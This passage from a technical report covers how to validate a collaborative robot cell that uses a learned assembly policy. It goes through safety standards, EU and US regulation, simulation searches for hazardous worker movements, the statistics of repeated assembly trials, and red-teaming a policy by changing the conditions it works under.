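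### What the integrator must validate before start-up

The validation clause of ISO 10218-2:2025 covers guards and protective devices, the settings of safety functions, the limits for contact with people, and complementary protective measures. ISO's method for validating force-limited applications is in an informative annex, as are the contact limits, so an integrator can use another method but still has to validate the limits.

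For the example cell, the tester should check that the controller contains the intended speed limit and the actual weight of the gripper and screwdriver, because a wrong weight can distort the arm's estimate of the contact force. The tester should then trigger each protective stop, measure the force and pressure of each expected contact, and record the version of the settings tested. DGUV says the customer must receive these force and pressure values.

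These are safety requirements, so they don't cover failure A. A cell that leaves every tenth plug unlatched could pass all of them.

### Learned safety functions in European and American law

In the EU, a collaborative cell counts as machinery, so the integrator has to issue a declaration of conformity and apply a CE mark. The Machinery Directive applies until January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues (2025) note in *AI-Driven Safety Systems* that the new regulation permits AI-based safety functions.

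As a condition of this permission, an independent body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", and the manufacturer can't certify it alone. Self-evolving control systems must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

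The policy in the example cell is not a safety function, but a trained camera system that holds the arm still whenever it detects a head would be. The wording is open to interpretation for a model that no longer learns after delivery, so an integrator should settle the question with an assessor before buying such a system.

The prototype by Di Paco and colleagues shows why the assessment may be difficult. It uses cameras and radio tags to monitor a lathe and a small cobot, and an expert system with fixed rules to determine whether to stop them. The team acknowledges that the system's performance level is hard to establish.

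They also argue that using two kinds of sensor makes the diagnosis more reliable, but this depends on how the system combines them. If each sensor detects a person 99% of the time and their errors are independent, a system that stops when either sensor signals misses one person in 10,000, while one that stops only when both signal misses about one in 50.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats an AI safety component as high-risk if product law requires an independent assessment. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, checks on training data, logging, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For machinery, an integrator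 should check in the amended text whether the duties apply directly or through the Machinery Regulation.

The United States relies mainly on voluntary standards. OSHA has no regulation specific to robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The American edition of ISO 10218 and RIA's test methods help them show they have met this duty. An American factory could therefore start the example cell without sending a contact test to any regulator, although it would have a weak defence if the screwdriver later injured someone.

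## Searching for dangerous situations in simulation

Contact and stopping tests measure what the arm does at points the tester has chosen, but they don't show how the worker's face and the moving screwdriver come to be in the same place. Engineers can search for those situations in simulation, where a virtual worker can lean into the cell thousands of times without anyone getting hurt. In this kind of search, called *falsification*, they state a safety condition and look for one case that breaks it. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the condition always holds.

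Tom Huck and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have published such searches for robot cells since 2020. The searches find most of the flaws that people plant in simulated cells, usually in fewer runs than random movement takes. A similar search could find failure B before anyone builds the cell, but only if the simulated policy moves the robot the way the real one would. This approach is much less promising for failure A.

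### Why random runs miss rare accidents

The simplest approach is to let the virtual worker move at random and count the collisions. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) explains that this often fails because a design flaw may cause an accident only in a very specific situation, and a detailed simulation allows a vast number of situations. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021), the worker has 36 possible movements at each of eight 0.2-second steps, which gives 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible runs of only 1.6 seconds each.

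The time a random search needs depends on the share of runs that are dangerous. Suppose the example cell jams on one plug in 1,000 and the arm swings round during one lean in 100. Failure B then occurs in one simulated cycle in 100,000, and a tester needs about 300,000 random cycles for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulating 500 short runs took about 30 minutes. At that speed, 300,000 cycles would take twelve and a half days.

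The tester can avoid most of this work by starting every run with the plug already jammed. The danger then appears in one run in 100, so 300 runs, or 18 minutes, give the same 95% chance of seeing it. The tester already knows from the hazard analysis that the jam matters, so it makes sense to use that knowledge before trying a cleverer search. The cleverer search is for cases where nobody knows the right starting point or where the danger is still rare after the jam.

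### How a guided search works

Huck and colleagues give each simulated moment a risk score and steer the worker towards movements that raise it. The 2022 study uses this version:

| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| The robot moves slower than 250 mm/s | 0 |
| The robot moves at 250 mm/s or faster without touching the worker | e⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the distance between them in metres |
| The robot touches the worker at 250 mm/s or faster | 1 + estimated contact force ÷ force limit for that body part |

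A fast robot half a metre away scores 0.61. If it presses on a hand with 70 N, half the clamping limit of 140 N, the score is 1.5. If it presses on a face with 130 N, twice the limit of 65 N, the score is 3. Contact always scores higher than a near miss, and the same force scores higher on a sensitive body part than on a hand.

The usual search algorithm in these studies is Monte Carlo tree search. It treats the worker's options as a tree in which each branch is a movement. At each step, the algorithm either adds a movement it hasn't tried there or repeats the known movement *a* with the highest value of

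*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c*√(*N*(*s*)/*N*(*s*,*a*))

*Q* is the average result of the runs that took movement *a* from situation *s*. *N*(*s*) counts the visits to that situation, *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how many of them continued with that movement, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is large for movements with few tries, which keeps the algorithm from settling too early on the first risky one. When the algorithm reaches a situation it hasn't visited before, it finishes the run with random movements and uses the simulator's result to update the averages along the whole path.

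### Results in cells with planted flaws

In the 2020 study, Huck and colleagues started with a safe simulated cell and introduced three flaws, one at a time. They narrowed the laser scanner's detection zone, moved the robot so that its elbow stuck out into a maintenance bay, and removed part of a fence. Two variants of the tree search found the resulting collisions in 28 and 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 14 for random movement.

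The 2021 study used six workplaces, each with one flaw. People who hadn't worked on the method designed the workplaces, so that the hazards wouldn't be too easy to find. A run counted as dangerous if the estimated contact force exceeded the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the affected body part. Huck and colleagues tried each search ten times per workplace and stopped each attempt after 320 runs.

| Planted flaw | Tree search: average runs needed | Random: average runs needed | Missed by tree search / random |
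|---|---|---|---|
| An opening in the barrier is too close to the robot's path | 16 | 37 | 0 / 0 |
| A sensor mat covers the front of the cell but not its sides | 132 | 203 | 1 / 4 |
| The robot slows down near people, but can still hit a head too hard | 83 | 116 | 0 / 1 |
| The robot reaches out too far to stop in time after someone crosses a light curtain | 15 | 29 | 0 / 0 |
| Two robots have separate scanner zones, and each zone stops only its own robot | 69 | 174 | 0 / 2 |
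| The speed limit ignores the weight of a heavy workpiece | 25 | 71 | 0 / 0 |

The tree search missed the flaw in one of 60 attempts and the random search in seven. Chance could explain this difference, since eight misses would split this unevenly about 6% of the time if the two searches were equally good. The stronger evidence for the tree search is the 2020 result and the fact that it needed fewer runs on average in all six workplaces.

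The third workplace is the most relevant to failure B, because the danger is a blow to the head from an arm that moves slowly enough to be safe for the rest of the body. The advantage is also least convincing there, because the averages differ by 33 runs, while the standard deviation across the ten random attempts was 113. A tester could reasonably use either search method to look for a hazard like this.

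The tree search missed a dangerous situation only once, in the cell with the sensor mat. The worker could reach round the fence from either side. On the right, the worker's hand met a slow part of the robot's arm near its base. This contact scored high but stayed below the force limit. The search kept returning to that side and never tried the dangerous one on the left.

### Varying the job as well as the movements

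Workers sometimes make mistakes, so *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* varies the order of the worksteps, the worker's walking speed and where the worker puts down a part. Six steps, each one of four actions (walk, pick up, wait, put down), can form 4,096 sequences. Rules exclude impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking it up, leaving 266.

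The search first simulates the orders of steps that differ from the normal job by the fewest basic errors, such as skipping a step or adding one. It then adjusts the walking speed and part position in the riskiest orders to make them more dangerous. With 500 simulation runs, it found 34 dangerous orders on average, while random sampling found 26.7. With 300 runs, it had no advantage, finding 16.9 while random sampling found 17.2.

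Ranking by errors suits failure B well. The worker does the normal job with one added step, leaning in to look, so the search would try this variation early. But someone would first have to include "lean in" in the search's list of possible actions.

The 2022 study adds a formal analysis before the simulation. Engineers first describe the cell as a set of states and events, such as "worker presses start" or "worker enters the workspace". Software then takes less than a second to list every sequence, up to a set length, that could put the worker in the workspace while the robot is active. The description deliberately omits timing, so the list includes sequences in which the robot would stop in time. The simulator then replays only the worker's part of each sequence and calculates how the robot responds.

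*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, Huck's doctoral thesis (2024), reports that this cut the number of sequences to simulate from 17,441 to 22 in the first test cell. The simulation confirmed that all 22 were dangerous. In a second, more complicated cell, it confirmed 44 of 83 and rejected the other 39 as false alarms. In both cells, the two-layer method found more dangerous sequences than either the tree search or random sampling.

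However, the formal layer missed 11 dangerous sequences in the second cell that the direct searches found. In some of these, the worker was bent over the workpiece and accidentally pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot then hit the worker's head. This resembles failure B, which also involved a still arm, a lowered head and a movement the worker didn't expect. The formal model didn't include an accidental elbow press, but the 3D simulation contained a button and an elbow, so the accident could happen there without anyone having thought of it.

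Huck notes that the formal layer is hard to build if the robot contains a neural network whose behaviour engineers don't fully understand. An engineer can avoid this problem by letting the modelled policy command any movement at any time, as in formal checking. But nearly every sequence with a worker near the arm would then count as potentially dangerous, so the formal layer would remove very few sequences.

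In the second cell, random sampling found more dangerous sequences than the tree search, probably because such sequences were common there. The tree search did better in the first cell, where they were rare.

### Reinforcement learning as the searcher

Tree search chooses from a fixed set of movements, while reinforcement learning can choose from a continuous range, such as any walking speed up to 1.5 m/s. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) used it to test the real control software of a mobile factory robot. The robot predicted where people would walk and steered around them, with laser scanners as a backup. A simulated person earned a reward for getting close to the moving robot and a much larger one for a collision. Collisions didn't count if the person walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

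The simulated person exploited a real design flaw, a gap between the front and rear scanner zones. The learned search caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, but it didn't find a much wider variety of them. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into up to nine types. Across nine set-ups, the learned search found more types than random movement in four, the same number in four and fewer in one. Variety matters because an integrator learns little about what can go wrong from repeats of the same collision.

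Those results are for a searcher whose reward was the highest risk score in each run. A second version, whose reward was the sum of the scores at every step, did worse, causing more collisions than random movement in only 19 of the 27 comparisons. It often provoked repeated near misses instead of a collision, because a collision would have ended the run and a long series of near misses gave a higher total reward.

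In *Falsification of Robot Safety Systems using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Andersson and Kara (2021) trained a program to search for collisions in ABB's robot simulator. It found collisions in one workstation, but its training was unstable, and it didn't work on similar workstations until they retuned its settings. An integrator with one small cell to check would probably do better with tree search or random runs, which need no training.

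### SASSI and the coverage of situations

York's SASSI method is meant to cover many combinations of situations, so that confidence in the cell doesn't rest on a search for the single worst run. Lesage and Alexander developed it in CSI:Cobot, a project to reduce the need for barriers around cobots.

One method turns each hazard and unsafe control action from York's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) into a formula that software can check during a simulation. For example, one hazard is an arm moving too fast near something. At every moment, "too fast" and "near" each get a value from 0 to 1, and the hazard gets the lower of the two. The run gets the highest value the hazard reaches. These values can also guide a search, with ten points for a hazard and one for an unsafe control action.

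To measure coverage, they check which combinations of components the tests have produced. For the example cell, three components could be "the arm is moving", "a head is near" and "the tip is exposed". They form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of true and false, so there are 12 combinations to cover. Four runs are enough:

| Run | Arm moving | Head near | Tip exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
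| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

These runs cover every pair, but none contains failure B, which needs all three components at once. A tester using this measure should therefore cover all eight combinations of the three components, and more if the accident needs more components.

Lesage and Alexander tried the method on a simplified version of the spot-welding cell, varying the arm's position, the operator's position and whether a speed restriction was on. Guided searches did no better than random ones on their measures, but they did help to narrow down the configurations and identify safety gaps.

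The model's simplicity may be part of the reason. It had no physics, so it counted even gentle contact as a collision. If a model makes hazards common, random runs will find them, as they did in the second cell of the two-layer study. The operator also stood still throughout each run, so the set-up could not produce an accident in which someone leans in during a pause.

### A search for failure B

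In the example cell, every run should start with a plug jammed halfway in, at an angle that varies between runs. The policy is the same version that will control the real arm, and it receives simulated camera images, forces and joint positions. The search controls only the worker, who starts to lean in when the arm is still, because testers would learn little about the robot from a person who breaks the condition by diving at a moving tool.

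| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Delay between the arm's pause and the start of the lean | 0 to 3 seconds |
| Speed of the head | 0.2 to 1 m/s |
| Final position of the eyes (three coordinates) | Anywhere the worker can reach above the fixture |
| Time spent looking | 0.5 to 10 seconds |

The search succeeds if it finds a simulation in which the screwdriver tip comes within 100 mm of an eye while moving faster than 10 mm/s. An actual hit isn't required, because a tip at full speed covers 100 mm in 0.4 seconds.

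The published risk score would not work for this cell because it is zero below 250 mm/s, the cell's speed limit. Nearly every movement of the tool would score zero, leaving no differences in score to guide the search. The contact part of the score doesn't work either, because there is no force limit for the eye.

Huck's thesis recommends building the score from the same quantities as the safety condition and avoiding large areas where it stays flat. For a distance *d* in millimetres between the tip and the nearer eye, this score does both:

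- While the tip moves faster than 10 mm/s, the score is e^(−*d*/100).
- Otherwise, it is 0.3 × e^(−*d*/100).

The result of a run is its highest score at any moment. A tip moving 100 mm from an eye scores 0.37, so a run breaks the condition exactly when its result is above 0.37. A face right next to a still tip scores at most 0.3, which is enough to steer the search towards runs where the worker leans in during a pause, but always scores below a real violation. Using the highest score instead of the sum also avoids rewarding a long series of near misses.

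The worker's lean is described by six numbers that vary. Trying five values for each gives 15,625 leans, which would take about 16 hours to simulate at the speed of the 2022 study. An integrator could therefore run this coarse grid over a weekend, then use tree search to look between the grid points. Camera images and a large policy would slow this down, perhaps by a lot.

The integrator needs to replay every violation, because some will involve a posture that no real person could hold. The realistic ones can then be repeated on the real cell, using a dummy head and replacing the screwdriver with a foam tip. They are also worth saving as a test set for retrained versions of the policy. Running this set would take little effort and could give early warning of a dangerous version, though a version that passes may still have new dangerous movements.

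### Where the simulation can mislead

The success rates above come from cells with a planted flaw that the virtual worker could reach, so they don't measure how many unknown flaws a search would miss in an ordinary cell. The robots in the studies by Huck and colleagues and by Lesage and Alexander followed a program or a conventional controller. Huck and colleagues expected their approach to be useful for neural networks because it treats the robot as a black box, but these experiments didn't test that.

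Their virtual worker is also crude. In the six-workplace study, it can bend its upper body in five directions but cannot move its neck separately. The contact estimate also ignores the robot's direction of motion, so an arm that is pulling away from the worker can count as dangerous. These simplifications are acceptable for checking a fence or a scanner zone. For failure B, a difference of a few centimetres determines whether the tip hits an eye, a cheek or nothing, so the model needs at least a movable head with two correctly placed eyes.

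Most of these searches also assume that the robot always responds the same way to the same behaviour. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers, so the same lean may produce a harmless retry 90% of the time and a dangerous swing 10% of the time. A search that tries each lean once would usually miss the swing. The tester would have to run that lean 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The tester should also record the random numbers for each run, because nobody can replay a violation without them.

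Simulated cameras are probably the biggest problem. In the mobile robot study, the simulator gave the controller the person's exact position. The policy in the example cell needs an image, and a rendered face above the fixture won't look quite like a real one. No demonstration shows a leaning worker, so we can't assume the policy responds to a rendered face the same way it responds to a real one. The search could report swings that never happen in the factory, or miss ones that do.

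Before relying on the results, the integrator can check whether the policy responds to simulated images as it does to real ones. With the arm's power off, the integrator places a dummy head at perhaps 50 positions in the real cell, and the policy calculates its next movement from the real camera image. The integrator then repeats the same positions in the simulator. If the policy calculates an upward retry from the real images but a straight downward one from the simulated images, the search is testing behaviour that the real robot would not show.

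The search can also replace the policy and choose the arm's movements as well as the worker's, within the limits that the safety functions enforce. The simulation then needs camera images only if a safety function relies on a camera. Like formal checking, this tests the safeguards rather than the policy, so the results stay useful after the policy is retrained. Most of the planted flaws that Huck's searches found were in safeguards, such as a zone that was too small or a stop that came too late.

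A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. After 300 random runs without a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such runs are dangerous. If the worker leans in once a day, that still allows a dangerous swing every 100 days. The estimate also applies only to the simulated worker's habits, which may differ from those of real people. A guided search doesn't support even this estimate, because its runs aren't a random sample. All 300 runs may have tested one harmless side of the cell, as happened with the sensor mat.

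The same kind of search could look for failure A by varying the plug's angle, position and friction until the policy reports success with the latch open. The simulator tracks the latch's state, so this condition is easy to check. But a small error in the simulated friction or the last half millimetre of travel could hide a real failure or produce a false one, so an integrator has to insert real plugs to measure how often they fail to latch.

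## Repeated assembly trials of learned robots

In a repeated trial, the finished cell assembles real parts repeatedly while someone counts the failures. This is the best way to measure failure A, an unlatched plug, because a few thousand insertions can show how often the policy causes it. A trial can't show that failure B, an eye injury, is rare enough, because nobody can run a cell for long enough. The published trials are too small for either purpose, and in some, a part counts as inserted even if nobody checked its latch.

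### How well learned robots insert and fasten parts

In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026) at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA taught an arm by imitation to insert five types of car connector, the closest match to the example cell's plug. Recording 300 demonstrations took about an hour, and the policy used a fixed greyscale camera and the forces at the wrist. With starting positions that varied by up to 20 mm and 10°, it succeeded in 92.8% of trials on average and in all 90 trials with one of the connectors. The group's earlier hand-programmed search succeeded in 76.7%. The group regards imitation as only a first training stage because industry needs a success rate close to 100%.

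Tighter fits are harder for learned robots. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) tested pegs of five shapes, with 15 trials per shape at each clearance (the gap between peg and hole). Robots trained by imitation alone succeeded 76% of the time at 1.5 mm, 24% at 0.25 mm and never at 0.05 mm. Adding reinforcement learning and touch sensing raised success to 79% at 0.25 mm and 67% at 0.05 mm. SwRI, an American research institute, notes that a tolerance below 0.1 mm may be finer than the robot's repeatability, so the arm has to insert the part by feel.

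In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained an insertion policy entirely in simulation. It could insert pegs with a clearance of 0.02 mm, succeeded in 95.0% of trials across eight real tasks it hadn't trained on, and scored 20 out of 20 on a public peg-in-hole benchmark. However, people had recorded the positions of the holes by guiding the arm by hand, so the policy didn't have to find them.

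Finding the socket with a camera seems to be a large part of the difficulty. In simulated connector insertions, *WireCraft* (2026) reports success rates of at least 77% for policies given exact positions and about 3% to 41% for policies that used camera images. *Robotic Agentic Platform for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Disassembly* (2026) found a similar gap in fastener removal with a real robot, tested on 204 fasteners. The robot succeeded 97% of the time at positions a person had taught it, 57% at positions from one camera scan, and 83% when it used the camera to correct the position during its approach. An integrator who can hold the housing in a precise fixture should therefore do so, even if the policy is said to work without one.

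The most realistic screw-driving test comes from the Chinese appliance maker Midea. In *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a robot drove three screws into the back of a washing machine in a full-size replica of an assembly line. The policy trained only on demonstrations finished all three screws in 58.0% of 200 attempts. Retraining it with the useful parts of the robot's own earlier attempts raised this to 81.5%. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) used at most a few hours of reinforcement learning to raise a vision-language-action model's success rate with a small M3 screw from 20% to 65%.

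*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best headline result, 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. The eight tasks include unscrewing, towel folding and pouring, but no connector insertion.

| Trial | Precision | Number of trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernbach and colleagues: five car connectors | Start varies by up to 20 mm and 10° | 90 per connector | 92.8% on average |
| *From Reach to Insert*: pegs of five shapes | 0.25 mm clearance | 75 | 79% |
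| *From Reach to Insert*: pegs of five shapes | 0.05 mm clearance | 75 | 67% |
| Hu and colleagues: three screws in a row | – | 200 | 81.5% |
| Xu and colleagues: one M3 screw | Alignment within 1 mm | 50 | 65% |
| Lei and colleagues: unscrewing | – | 50 for each of two policies | 100% |

HIL-SERL, a 2024 method in which a person corrects the robot during training, had already scored 100% on a range of tasks, according to Lei and colleagues. But when Xu and colleagues tested it on an Ethernet plug, using the same amount of data as for their own method, it failed to learn the task properly. An integrator therefore can't assume that a method with a perfect score on one task and set-up will do as well on a different plug.

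A high success rate is much harder to reach when a task has several steps. If Hu and colleagues' three screws failed independently, the 81.5% success rate for all three implies about 93.4% per screw. At that rate, four screws would all succeed only 76% of the time, and the example cell would produce about 240 bad units a day from screw failures alone. To get below one bad unit in 1,000, the plug and the four screws can each fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

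### What the trials count as a success

Kernbach and colleagues divide connector installation into inserting the plug, locking it and verifying the electrical contact, but they tested only the insertion. In the car door trials, the gripper hit the door when the plug was about 80% of the way in, so they counted that depth as a success. They argue that finding the socket is the hard part and that a simple force-controlled push can do the rest. They may well be right, but in the example cell a plug at 80% depth is a misassembly.

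*Event2Reward* (2026) counts a computer memory module as inserted once it is fully seated, even if the retaining clips have not engaged. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) scores nuts and screws by the share of the required turns that the robot completes. A screw that stops at 90% of those turns gets most of the score, although it would be loose in a product.

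A poor definition of success can also cause failures. In *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a policy repeatedly dropped a nut onto a bolt instead of seating it, flipping the nut each time. The researchers suspect the cause was the reward, which required a particular side of the nut to face up even though both sides were the same. After they removed that condition and adjusted how far the arm moved at each step, the policy completed the task.

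*SHaRe-RL* (2025) is a better model for the example cell because its industrial connectors have tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 mm and a final snap-in. The robot learns only the fine insertion, and scripted movements do the rest. With any method, an integrator should check how the trial defines success before looking at the success rate. A trial is useful for failure A only if it counts an unlatched plug as a failure, which requires checking every plug with something better than the camera the policy already uses.

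### What the failures look like

When attempts failed in Kernbach and colleagues' trials, the plug usually caught on the edge of the socket while the robot stayed where it was. More rarely, the robot missed the socket and moved past it. No connector broke, which they credit to the force control.

Xu and colleagues report that before reinforcement learning, their model often approached the Ethernet port, backed off slightly, adjusted and tried again, sometimes several times. Afterwards it usually inserted the plug in one movement. If the first push failed, it kept up the pressure and wiggled the plug, a movement that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

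The pause and the retry together make up failure B. The average failure rate in the connector trials was 7.2%. If plugs got stuck at that rate in the example cell, a cell running round the clock would jam about every 20 minutes. That is close to the 15-minute interval at which exposure counts as frequent and the speed limit would need level e.

An arm that is barely moving may also be pushing hard. *RedVLA* (2026) describes a robot that tried to open a drawer, met an obstacle and stayed almost still while pressing with more than 100 N, well above the 65 N clamping limit for a face. Trials should therefore record forces as well as successes, as *Learning to Leverage Compliance* (2026) does for four connector tasks. Burn and colleagues suggest also counting how often the arm exceeds its force limits and how often a safety function intervenes.

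### How many trials are enough

If every trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be | Bad units a day in the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
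| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 90 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a slightly wider range for the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, with a lower limit of 83.2%, because it uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between both ends. Either convention is fine if the tester chooses it beforehand.

Showing a failure rate under 0.1% takes about 3,000 successes in a row, or three days of production. That is a reasonable amount of testing for a cell that will run for years. If the robot fails on one plug, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to show the same rate.

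The policy also needs a failure rate well below 0.1% to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. Even one that fails once in 10,000 trials would have at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests. The integrator should therefore decide before the test how many failures to allow.

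A small number of trials also gives weak evidence about which of two policies is better. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Even with this gap, there is an 11% chance that the second policy is better.

### What breaks the sums

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may not be if they share a set-up, an operator or one continuous run. *A Balanced Data Diet* reports 50 gear trials from about 15 minutes of continuous running. This is a sensible way to measure the robot's speed, but the light barely changes in 15 minutes, so the trials may not be independent.

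Suppose the example cell's 3,000 plugs come in 30 trays of 100, and plugs from the same tray tend to fail together because they share a mould or a supplier. With *m* plugs per tray and a correlation ρ between them, the *n* trials are equivalent to roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 reduces 3,000 trials to about 275, and the plausible failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Spreading the trials over different shifts, suppliers and batches takes little extra work and avoids most of this loss.

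Combining results from different tests causes a similar problem. Lei and colleagues report 1,000 successes across eight tasks and two variants of the policy. Each variant had 50 unscrewing trials, so its failure rate on that task could plausibly be nearly 6%. Kernbach and colleagues report 90 successes in 90 trials, but these came from three separately trained versions with 30 trials each. For any one version, 30 successes in 30 trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5%.

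After a robot is retrained, the count of trials has to start again from zero. Kernbach and colleagues trained the same networks on the same demonstrations several times, changing only the random starting point. For some networks, the success rate varied with a standard deviation of around 40 percentage points, although it varied far less for their preferred network. The error calculated during training didn't reliably predict success, so they had to test each version on the real robot.

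More training data doesn't guarantee improvement. When Hu and colleagues trained on all of the robot's earlier attempts instead of only the useful parts, success on the three screws fell from 58.0% to 50.5%. Two equally good policies, tested 200 times each, would show a gap that large about 13% of the time, so the fall may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra data helped. An integrator who retrains the robot every month and tests each version on 3,000 units would spend 36 days a year on testing.

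Changing a robot's speed can affect its success rate as much as retraining it. *FreeSpeed* (2026) took policies that succeeded 93.8% of the time on four real tasks, none specific to assembly, and played their movements faster. Success fell to 77.5% at double speed, 38.8% at triple and 11.2% at quadruple. A more careful way of speeding up kept it above 90%. This is another reason to fix the example cell's speed settings before the trials start.

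The last problem is stopping the trials when the results look good. If an engineer restarts the count after each failure and stops at the first run of 50 successes, a policy that fails 5% of the time will pass after about 240 trials on average. One that fails 10% of the time will pass after about 1,900, which is less than two days of production. The engineer can avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance.

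Another solution is a sequential test, whose stopping rules let testers look at the results early without inflating the error. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) proposes one for comparing two policies, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to measurements other than pass or fail. *Physical AI* reports that such a test can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%. The test can show that a new version seats plugs better than the old one, but not that the new version's failure rate is below 0.1%.

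### Why trials can't settle failure B

For injuries, the relevant measure is dangerous failures per hour. If they occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which drops to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, therefore takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years on one cell running day and night.

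A hundred identical cells could collect those hours in about three and a half years. But throughout the test, nobody could retrain the policy, and workers would be standing next to the arms.

Most of the hours would also be irrelevant to failure B, which can occur only when a worker's face is near the tool. If a worker leans in once a day, a three-day assembly trial includes only three such moments. Running the cell without a worker is safer, but the trial would then include none.

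The assembly trial provides some inputs for the safety analysis. Its log can record how often plugs jam, how long the arm pauses and how high the screwdriver swings on a retry. If 3,000 cycles include 300 jams, the integrator knows before start-up that workers will often lean in.

### Changed light, parts and camera positions

A success rate applies only to the conditions tested. The success rate of Lei and colleagues' policies fell from 100% to an average of 90% when the researchers changed the objects' surface, material or shape without retraining. Kernbach and colleagues kept the camera and lighting fixed on the grounds that a factory can control both, which is reasonable if the factory does so.

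It is hard to guess which changes in conditions will affect a learned robot's performance. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues trained two diffusion policies to grasp objects and ran more than 500 real trials under twelve changed conditions, including coloured light, a different background and a laptop on the table. Both policies normally succeeded about 65% of the time. Changing the table's height cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

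That second result covers only whether the robot grasped the object, so it does not rule out failure B. A policy can complete its task with a person nearby and still swing a tool past that person's face.

With 20 trials per condition, a tester can reliably find only large effects. If a new lamp makes the policy fail 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that all 20 trials will succeed and the tester will miss the problem. At a 5% failure rate, that chance rises to 36%. Showing that the failure rate stays under 1% takes 300 trials without a failure in each condition, so the tester needs a way to choose the few conditions to test that thoroughly.

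### Searching for conditions that break a policy

Red teaming means deliberately looking for conditions that make a system fail. Majumdar and colleagues wanted to do this without running the robot in every condition. They used an image generator to edit camera images from normal runs, for instance by adding a person beside the table. Then they fed 100 edited images per condition to the robot's policy and measured how far its internal representation of each one was from those of normal images. They used the share of edited images whose representations were unusually far from normal as the predicted failure rate.

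The predictions differed from the real success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. They are far too coarse to distinguish a 0.1% plug failure rate from a 1% rate, but accurate enough to rank conditions and choose which ones to test on the real cell. They also showed where more training would help. About an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three worst conditions raised success there by a factor of two to seven.

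The method can't find problems that don't show up in an image. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that is heavier but looks the same. In the example cell, a stiffer latch or a more slippery plug would also look the same, so image editing could easily miss a cause of failure A.

Other methods run the policy and search for the conditions under which it performs worst. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) varies the positions of objects and cameras. Its search keeps a collection of different failures and is rewarded for finding conditions worse than similar earlier ones, so it does not report the same weakness repeatedly. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) changes the shapes of objects and finds that small changes can make grasping and drawer-opening policies fail badly. For the example cell,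 this suggests testing plugs from a worn mould and from every supplier.

The wording of instructions matters only for policies that take written ones. Majumdar and colleagues mention separate work in which researchers look for failures by rewording instructions in simulation. In a cell with one job, the integrator can avoid the issue by storing one tested instruction and blocking edits to it.

### Defects that escape inspection

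Only failures that the inspection misses reach the customer. If the policy leaves 1% of plugs unlatched, the example cell makes ten bad units a day. An inspection that catches 95% of them lets one through every two days. At the 7.2% failure rate from the connector trials, the same inspection would let through between three and four a day.

The 95% is an average over different kinds of defects, so it can be misleading. Suppose eight of the ten bad plugs are visibly crooked and two look latched. A camera that catches all the crooked plugs but neither of the others misses two a day, four times as many as you would expect from the 95%. Failure A gets past the inspection this way, and a second camera at a similar angle would help very little.

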